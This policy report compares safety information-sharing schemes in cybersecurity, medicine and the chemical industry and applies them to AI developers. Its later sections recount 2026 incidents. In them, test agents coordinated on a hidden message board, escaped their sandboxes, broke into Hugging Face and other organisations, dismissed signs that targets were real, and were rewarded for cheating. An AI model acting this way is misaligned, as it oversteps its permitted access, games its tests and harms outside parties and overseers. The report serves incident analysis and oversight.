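American airlines and nuclear operators share safety information under regulators that can suspend a pilot or close a plant. Three other American schemes put less pressure on participants, and their results were mixed or poor. In cybersecurity and medicine, Congress gave organisations strong legal protection for sharing information. Chemical companies promised to run cleaner and safer plants, and for years nobody outside the industry checked whether they did.

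### How companies share warnings about cyberattacks

Sharing information should be easy in cybersecurity, because a technical trace of an attacker reveals very little about the company that found it. When a bank receives an email with malicious software attached, it can send the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file to its information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The centre's staff check the report, leave out the bank's name if the bank prefers, and pass the details to other members, who can then block the same email. President Clinton called for such centres in a 1998 directive on protecting essential services. Banks opened theirs in 1999, and electricity companies, hospitals and other sectors have them too.

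Companies still worried that sharing could get them sued, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out its main protections. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. Competitors can exchange that information without breaking antitrust law, but the Act doesn't let them exchange prices, customer lists or plans for competing. Public-records laws don't apply to what a company shares under the Act.

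The Act also protects legal privilege and limits regulatory use of shared information, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes. Agencies can't use a company's warning to take enforcement action over that company's lawful activities, though they may use it when writing security rules. The Act creates no duty to act on a warning, which should reassure lawyers who would rather their company received none.

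Some AI findings probably qualify for these protections. The Act covers methods of defeating security controls, which could include a jailbreak. It would be hard to apply to a warning that a model can help design a pathogen, because that isn't a threat to a computer system. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks.

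### The decline of the government's automated exchange

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). A participant connects its security equipment to a government server, and the machines exchange warnings automatically. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs the service. The 2015 Act, which many people call "CISA 2015", has the same initials as the agency.

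The table's figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. The last column counts both signs of attack and defensive measures.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
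| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of items shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, left. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the agency stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS.

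The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million items, not much more than in 2023.

The inspector general blamed much of the loss of participants on CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. The agency had no strategy for doing so, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explanation. At least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. CISA then planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS, but reorganised its offices and never launched it.

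Participants also had trouble using the information. An earlier review by DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving its quality, while participation was still rising. CISA officials later said that participants minded the volume less than the difficulty of picking out what mattered to their sector. A hospital's security equipment may have room for only some of the warnings, and unsorted data gives its staff little help in choosing. Many commercial security products also couldn't read the format AIS used. CISA has added a score to each item so that participants can filter out doubtful ones.

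The participants who spoke to the inspector general found AIS useful. But only 10 of the 135 organisations approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

These figures cover only part of American sharing about cyberattacks. ISACs can take part in AIS and pass warnings to their own members, so one participant may represent hundreds of companies. Organisations also share information through email, written reports and private services. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by several inspectors general, concluded that sharing of threat information improved in 2023 and 2024. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had found in 2023 that all seven agencies involved had developed the policies and procedures the Act required,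 though an agency can meet those requirements while the number of participants falls.

The Act's legal protections remained fully in force throughout the fall in participation. Companies that left AIS after 2020 were as protected from lawsuits as when they joined, so a lack of protection can't explain why they left.

### An Act on short extensions

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years. It has since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A further extension ran to 30 September 2026. Congress then moved the date to 11 December 2026 in a temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). At the start of December, the Act was in force but due to expire within days.

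The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the bill would also add a definition of AI to the law. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long extension. He wants it to include a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with sharing warnings about attacks. The narrow exemption for AI companies proposed by Senators Banks and Schiff is reportedly attached to the annual defence bill as well, so a failure to agree on that bill could delay both the extension and the exemption.

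The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter. If companies shared information only because of the protections, sharing should have fallen sharply once the protections' future became uncertain. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) similarly says that companies find it hard to build a long-term programme around a law that may expire within months.

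The test is weak because one lapse lasted six weeks and the other a few days, and information companies had shared before the lapses stayed protected. Experts GAO consulted for a November 2026 report saw uncertainty over liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Both views could be right, because an established member of a sharing group already has contacts, equipment and lawyers who approved the arrangement years ago. A company considering its first exchange has none of these, so a gap in protection is more likely to stop it.

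### The AI-ISAC that has not appeared

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI. DHS would lead it, with help from CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. These organisations use AI models but don't belong to the FMF, so they can't receive the warnings its members exchange.

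The plan set no deadline for the centre, and no announcement of its opening had been found by December 2026. Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels such as ISACs instead of creating new ones. That advice suits the FMF, which runs one of these channels, but the history of AIS gives it some independent support. DHS would also have fewer resources for setting up a new centre. Daniel said that CISA had sent out fewer alerts over the previous year, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding.

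An AI-ISAC would face the sorting problem too. A hospital can do little with a report of a jailbreak that only the model's developer can fix. It needs to know whether to switch off a tool, restrict what it can access or watch for certain kinds of requests. Someone would have to turn the developer's finding into that advice for each sector.

### Legal privilege for hospitals

Hospitals had a stronger legal reason than most companies to keep quiet about mistakes, because a frank account could help an injured patient win a lawsuit. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tried to remove that reason. It provided for patient safety organisations (PSOs), outside bodies that collect reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and advise on preventing harm.

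If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two bottles look alike, the hospital can prepare an analysis of the error and send it to its PSO, which may have received similar reports from elsewhere. The Act makes the analysis privileged, so with narrow exceptions the patient's lawyers can't obtain it or use it in court. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so the patient can still find out what happened and sue. The Act also bars the hospital from punishing the nurse for reporting the error in good faith.

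The protection has gaps. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the federal Act to withhold records of harmful events that state law required them to keep. A hospital that reports the same facts to its PSO and a state agency therefore can't be sure of keeping both reports out of court.

Even so, many hospitals joined. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in *Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges* (2019) that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, worked with a PSO. Of those hospitals, 97% found their PSO valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later harm. Many hospitals that hadn't joined thought a PSO would duplicate safety work they already did.

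Hospitals had another reason to join besides privilege. Under the 2010 health care law, insurers that sell plans through the public exchanges may contract with a hospital of more than 50 beds only if it works with a PSO or uses an accepted alternative, so larger hospitals that do neither could lose business. The 97% figure is the hospitals' own opinion, and a hospital that found its PSO useless would probably have left.

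### Harm that hospital staff never report

A PSO can analyse only what hospitals send it, and hospitals often don't know about their own mistakes. The same inspector general measured this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors and nurses reviewed the records of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and identified cases where care had harmed them. Every hospital in the study had an incident reporting system, but staff had reported only about 14% of these cases.

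Staff didn't regard about 62% of the events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but hadn't in these cases. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't seem to have been the main reason events went unreported. A list of reportable events and some training would probably have helped more than legal privilege, which can't prompt staff to report an event they don't recognise as reportable.

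The first PSOs began work only after those patients left hospital, so the 14% figure can't show whether the 2005 Act succeeded. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), a later study by the inspector general, examined patients who left hospital in October 2018. PSOs had been operating for almost ten years by then, and hospitals still missed about half of the harm. That study counted harm detected in other ways as well as through staff reports, so comparing the two results doesn't reliably measure improvement.

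If hospitals capture half of harmful events and 59% of hospitals work with a PSO, at most about 30% of all harmful events can reach a PSO, even if hospitals pass on everything they capture. This rough limit assumes that hospitals with and without a PSO treat similar numbers of patients and are equally good at noticing harm.

The reviewers found the missing events because they read patients' records instead of waiting for reports. AI developers could similarly have an independent team read a random sample of logs from their test environments and compare the escapes it finds with those staff had reported. The developers would then learn how much their reporting system misses before relying on it to warn anyone else.

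### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

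American members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents, transport and informing local communities. The programme was more a promise of good conduct than a system for exchanging warnings, though members compared their progress at meetings. As with the AI pledges, competitors made public promises after an alarm and hoped to avoid stricter regulation. Every member of the industry association had to sign up, but companies assessed their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no company for failing to keep the promise.

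King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used public records of toxic emissions from roughly 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and compared each plant's emissions with what would be normal for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

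Because companies chose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading. Members might look worse only because they had older plants. King and Lenox therefore first studied which companies joined, then compared how quickly each group improved. This method accounts for lasting differences such as old equipment, but works less well for a company that joined because it expected its pollution to rise.

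In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with the problem differently, by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should have no other effect on its pollution. Suppose one group of companies is more likely to join for a reason unconnected with its plants. If those companies' pollution then changes differently from everyone else's, membership is the likely cause. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so members could truthfully report progress while polluting more than they would have outside it.

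The estimate is reliable only if the chosen factors have no hidden link to pollution, which nobody can prove. But two studies using different methods failed to find the benefit the industry had promised. If pollution did increase, it may be because membership reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the companies.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found a much better result for accidents: membership cut the likelihood of one by an estimated 69% or so. Members may have followed the codes more closely where doing so also protected their own companies. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while people living nearby bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

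### What checks and expulsion changed

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, tightened the programme in the 2000s. Rather than relying on members to grade themselves, it required outside auditors to certify each member's system for managing health, safety and the environment. It also began publishing figures on members' performance. However, the auditors certify that a company has a working management system, but not that it pollutes less.

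Sanctions can also change who joins a scheme. In an invented example, the good name that comes with membership is worth 5 to a company that pollutes heavily and 2 to a clean one, because the heavy polluter has more suspicion to overcome. Following the rules would cost the polluter 10 and the clean company 1. If nobody checks, the polluter joins, ignores the rules and gains 5. The clean company gains 1 by joining and complying, but that gain shrinks as customers learn that the polluter is also a member. If the scheme checks members and expels those that break the rules, the polluter stays out because complying would leave it 5 worse off, and the clean company still gains 1.

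Lenox and Nash found some evidence for this in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), which compared four trade association programmes. Companies that polluted more tended to join Responsible Care. The forestry industry's programme, which expelled members, avoided this problem. Because the study covered only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain part of the result.

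### Protection, checks and the AI pledges

| Scheme | What it protected | What it could observe | Whether it could punish | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS, under the 2015 Act | Companies, from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory use of what they shared | Warnings that participants chose to send | No | Participants fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024, and the volume depended on one or two contributors |
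| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals' analyses of errors, from use in court | Events that staff noticed and hospitals passed on | No | Over half of hospitals joined, but hospitals still missed about half of harmful events |
| Responsible Care, before certification | Members' reputation; no legal protection | Members' assessments of themselves | It could expel members but did not | Pollution fell no faster than outside the programme, though accidents probably fell |

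Legal protection removes one reason not to share information, but it doesn't make a warning useful to the recipient or give the sender anything in return. If Congress passes the exemption for AI companies, a developer's lawyers will have one less objection to describing an escape, but its executives may still keep quiet to protect its reputation.

Dependence on a few contributors is an even greater risk for the Frontier Model Forum's channel, which has six members instead of hundreds. If one developer supplies most of the useful findings, its departure could damage the channel as a single federal agency's departure damaged AIS in 2022. The Forum warns that an information-sharing scheme needs a governance structure that can sustain participation. Publishing the share of findings that comes from the largest contributor, without naming the company, would show how much the channel depends on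 it.

Responsible Care's experience is most relevant to the FMF's plan to let outside companies join its information sharing. A developer with weak safeguards could gain useful warnings by joining, and also a better reputation, since customers might take its participation as a sign that its models are safe. The FMF shouldn't necessarily exclude such a developer, which may need the warnings most. But it could require companies that join to keep audited records of what they contribute and what they fix, and suspend those that receive warnings without contributing or fixing anything.

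## Whether developers have kept their promises

Responsible Care's members graded themselves for years before researchers compared their claims with pollution records. AI developers' private exchanges leave no such public record, so researchers have scored what the companies publish. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also described tests in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies' accounts show how long each took to notice the break-ins and whom it told.

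### Scores for the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the points, then settled the rest with their co-authors.

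The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The FMF's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have scored higher because they publish more about their models than companies such as Adobe or Palantir, which mainly sell other things, so the gap doesn't show that membership improved their conduct.

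Four of the indicators concern information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Sharing that goes beyond what the company publishes |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 | Agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI |
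| Has set up or joined a forum | 16 of 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the same institute |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | Mostly membership of the FMF |

The only firm promise in the sharing commitment was to join a forum. Every company kept it, because joining the consortium was enough to count. Without the point for joining, the average score for information sharing falls from 53% to 37.5%.

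The scores can be too low or too high. A company that privately warned its rivals every week would get no credit unless it published something about the warnings. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and that a company may not have the right to reveal what it exchanged with others. A company could also earn the point for a forum that shares information on risks without ever sending that forum a warning. The FMF's members earned this point before they signed their sharing agreement in March 2025.

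Meta claimed to have met the sharing commitment by publishing information about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave it no credit for this under information sharing because the material was public. They still gave Meta the point for sharing with other companies, based on other evidence.

Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 MIT Technology Review article for which the journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the first seven signatories directly. Six answered, and she too found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on red-teaming or watermarking. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions, which gives outsiders specific claims to check but doesn't prove them.

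### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that advocates regulation of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, along with answers to a questionnaire that only five of the companies filled in.

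The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models came close to specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Although these commitments concern pausing rather than sharing information, they show that a company can avoid breaking any voluntary promise by rewriting it before it applies.

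FLI isn't a neutral judge. Several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are well known for warning about AI, and Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models. The letter grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, and the finding about pauses less so, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

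In the index's 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It described the details of how the FMF's members used their sharing agreement as "unclear", and found no visible evidence that xAI regularly shared information about incidents with other companies. OpenAI said in its answers to FLI's questionnaire that it had staff on call for incidents and set thresholds for escalating them to more senior people.

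### OpenAI's early signals

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, with some safeguards switched off. It relied on a test environment that should have kept the models off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find answers to the test.

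According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents that should have been working separately started leaving one another messages on an internal server. By 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. Cyber Security 360's *OpenAI* explains that a monitoring system flagged further suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

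On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages on the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

According to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026), agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent was using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

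OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own systems, and its investigators found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had used. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

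For four days, the two companies were in contact and each had part of the explanation. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done. Some of OpenAI's staff had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet, but they did not know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Information sharing failed first inside OpenAI. A company can't warn its rivals about a problem if the team that sees it doesn't tell the people who decide what to share. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had at least three such signals in the seven weeks before the attack. Somebody had also seen warning signs before the accidents of TWA Flight 514 and Three Mile Island.

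### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role, Anthropic began looking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the first signs that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in which three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

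Claude was told in its instructions for each test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that had built the test environments. In the most damaging case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems.

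O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the break-ins. That makes Anthropic's disclosure more impressive than OpenAI's in one respect, because Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was looking for its source, while nobody was looking for the source of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed. The risk that a victim would trace a break-in may have influenced Anthropic, but in July that risk was small. Anthropic also stood to gain from speaking soon after OpenAI. Its post stresses that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while Claude had used a connection that somebody left open.

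Incidents like these are hard to find by sampling. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Reviewers of hospital records could measure unreported harm with a sample because harm to patients was fairly common. To find model escapes, developers need software that searches every transcript and people to check the results.

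In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found some that its full search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

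That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out milder cases, and Anthropic relied on its own model to judge the transcripts. The four incidents also don't include one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

### How long each step took

All the dates in the table are in 2026.

| Step | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, fourth incident |
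|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | January |
| Developer discovers it | Alarm on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 24 July | August |
| Developer tells those affected | Hugging Face on 20 July; notices to others continuing on 28 July | 27 July, though one organisation had not been reached by 30 July | By September |
| Developer tells a government | Not mentioned in the first announcement | Not mentioned in the first announcement | Not mentioned in the company's summary |
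| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July | September |
| First to tell the public | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Time from event to discovery | 8 days | Three to four months for the earliest | Six to eight months |
| Time from discovery to first notice | 1 day | 3 days | Unclear |
| Time from discovery to public announcement | 2 days | 6 days | Less than two months |

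Both companies told the affected organisations and the public about the July cases within a week of finding them, but finding them took much longer. In the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, more than 90% of the time between the event and the announcement had passed before the company knew about it. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by months, compared with a few days for quicker reporting.

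The length of OpenAI's delay depends on what counts as discovery. Its security alarm went off eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. But if discovery means the moment when a team first saw agents on the internet, in late May, OpenAI knew of the underlying problem for about eight weeks before it told the public. Other developers could have learned from that earlier near miss, although OpenAI would probably reply, fairly, that it and the July attack were different events.

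On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to say that, besides affecting Hugging Face, its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI was contacting the services' owners directly and had reported flaws in the internal server's software to the company that makes it. It was sensible to warn organisations that could fix something at once, but developers with similar test environments also needed to know.

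The two companies' first announcements don't mention governments, so readers can't tell whether the companies informed officials before the public, at the same time or not at all. Both companies deal regularly with government testers and could have notified them confidentially without leaving a public record.

Meta later disclosed that one of its models had also reached beyond its test environment, as Infosecurity Magazine notes.

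### What the companies published, and why it took time

OpenAI gave its first account two days after the alarm, but took another five weeks to publish a full report. By 24 July, executives at other AI companies were pressing it for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee, and would publish what it learned when it finished. Greg Brockman, its president, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

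Developers that run many agents at once could have used an earlier warning that the agents might start working together without permission. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first revealed the agents' message board at the Black Hat conference on 5 August. That was 16 days after OpenAI had connected its models to the attack, and about ten weeks after its staff had first seen agents using such a board.

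The full 37-page report was useful, and OpenAI's summary of it includes several findings that embarrass the company. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then rewarded them.

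A rival can use both findings by checking its own tests for impossible tasks and looking for rewards that encourage cheating. The second finding also reveals something about how OpenAI trains its models, which is the kind of detail that the invented developer Alder kept from its rivals.

Anthropic published its first account of the incidents quickly and corrected it later. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It argued that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this after a closer study found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It said it had limited its first analysis so that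 it could disclose the incidents promptly.

The correction changes what a rival should do. A developer that read only the July account might check only its network settings. One that also read the September account would test whether its models explain away signs that a target is real as well. When Anthropic recreated the most worrying incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

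Anthropic's approach seems better for other developers, provided the company publishes the correction, because even an early account with mistakes lets them start looking the same day. Anthropic also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study, but initially held back the rest to protect the organisations affected. Neither company cited competition or antitrust law in its first announcement as a reason for withholding anything.

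Both companies brought in outside investigators, but on different terms. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack on the same day as OpenAI's report. But according to Fortune, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the signals that staff missed in May and June, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of those signals.

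Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

### How the warning reached other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and it had found three incidents within three days of that announcement. It then urged other developers to search their own records. Meta's disclosure came after that appeal, though the timing alone doesn't show that the appeal prompted it.

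Anthropic also used OpenAI's experience to test its own models. It built new tests based partly on incidents that other companies had disclosed, including one test inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. This is better evidence that sharing works than anything the FMF has published about its private channel, because a named company describes what it learned from a rival and what it did next.

An earlier warning might have achieved more. If OpenAI had told other developers on 26 May that its agents were reaching the internet, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April incident by 29 May, eight weeks sooner, and might have prevented any incidents in between. But Anthropic might not have acted on such a warning, because a note about odd behaviour on an internal server is less alarming than news of an attack on a well-known company.

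A warning could also have come from the contractor, Irregular, which built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. A contractor that works for several developers can warn all of them about a fault in its tests. But Irregular had nothing to pass on before July, because neither it nor Anthropic knew about the open connection. If either had read the logs of the first break-in in January, they could probably have closed the connection before the incidents that began in April.

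Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, so from then on Irregular knew enough to warn others. Anthropic wrote in its July post that the contractor was carrying out its own investigation, but did not say whether it had alerted anyone else. A contractor may also owe each client confidentiality. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Developers could add a clause allowing a tester to tell its other clients about faults in the test environment, without naming the company where it found them.

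It isn't clear whether the FMF played any part. Neither OpenAI's announcement of 21 July nor Anthropic's of 30 July mentions it. Members may have exchanged technical details in confidence after 21 July without outsiders knowing. But Anthropic gives OpenAI's public announcement as the reason for its search, so any earlier private warning didn't prompt it. OpenAI also had only a day between learning that its models had attacked Hugging Face and announcing it publicly, which left little time for a private warning about the attack.

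The late-May activity is the better test of the FMF's agreement. A model's ability to get around its isolation could count as a capability of concern, so OpenAI could have sent a warning under the agreement weeks before the attack. If it sent none, it still may not have broken a promise, because neither the agreement, as the FMF describes it, nor the White House commitments set a minimum that a company must share. For the same reason, the companies can't cite these incidents as proof that they kept their promises to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic published their most useful disclosures, so developers outside the FMF could read them too.

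## What changes when the law requires reports

None of the pledges sets a minimum for what a developer must share. Laws in California, New York and the European Union do, but only for reports to the authorities. Their thresholds are also high enough that a developer might obey all three laws without reporting some of the 2026 escapes.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Four kinds of event count:

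- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

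Only the last of these can happen without anyone suffering harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended Act takes most of its definitions from California's law. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, went further and would have covered cases where a model acted without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

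### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to report "serious incidents". These are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

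The Act requires companies to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, then an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role in it and the root cause. Signatories must also check news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they have missed, and give customers and outsiders a way to report incidents. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still report incidents under the Act.

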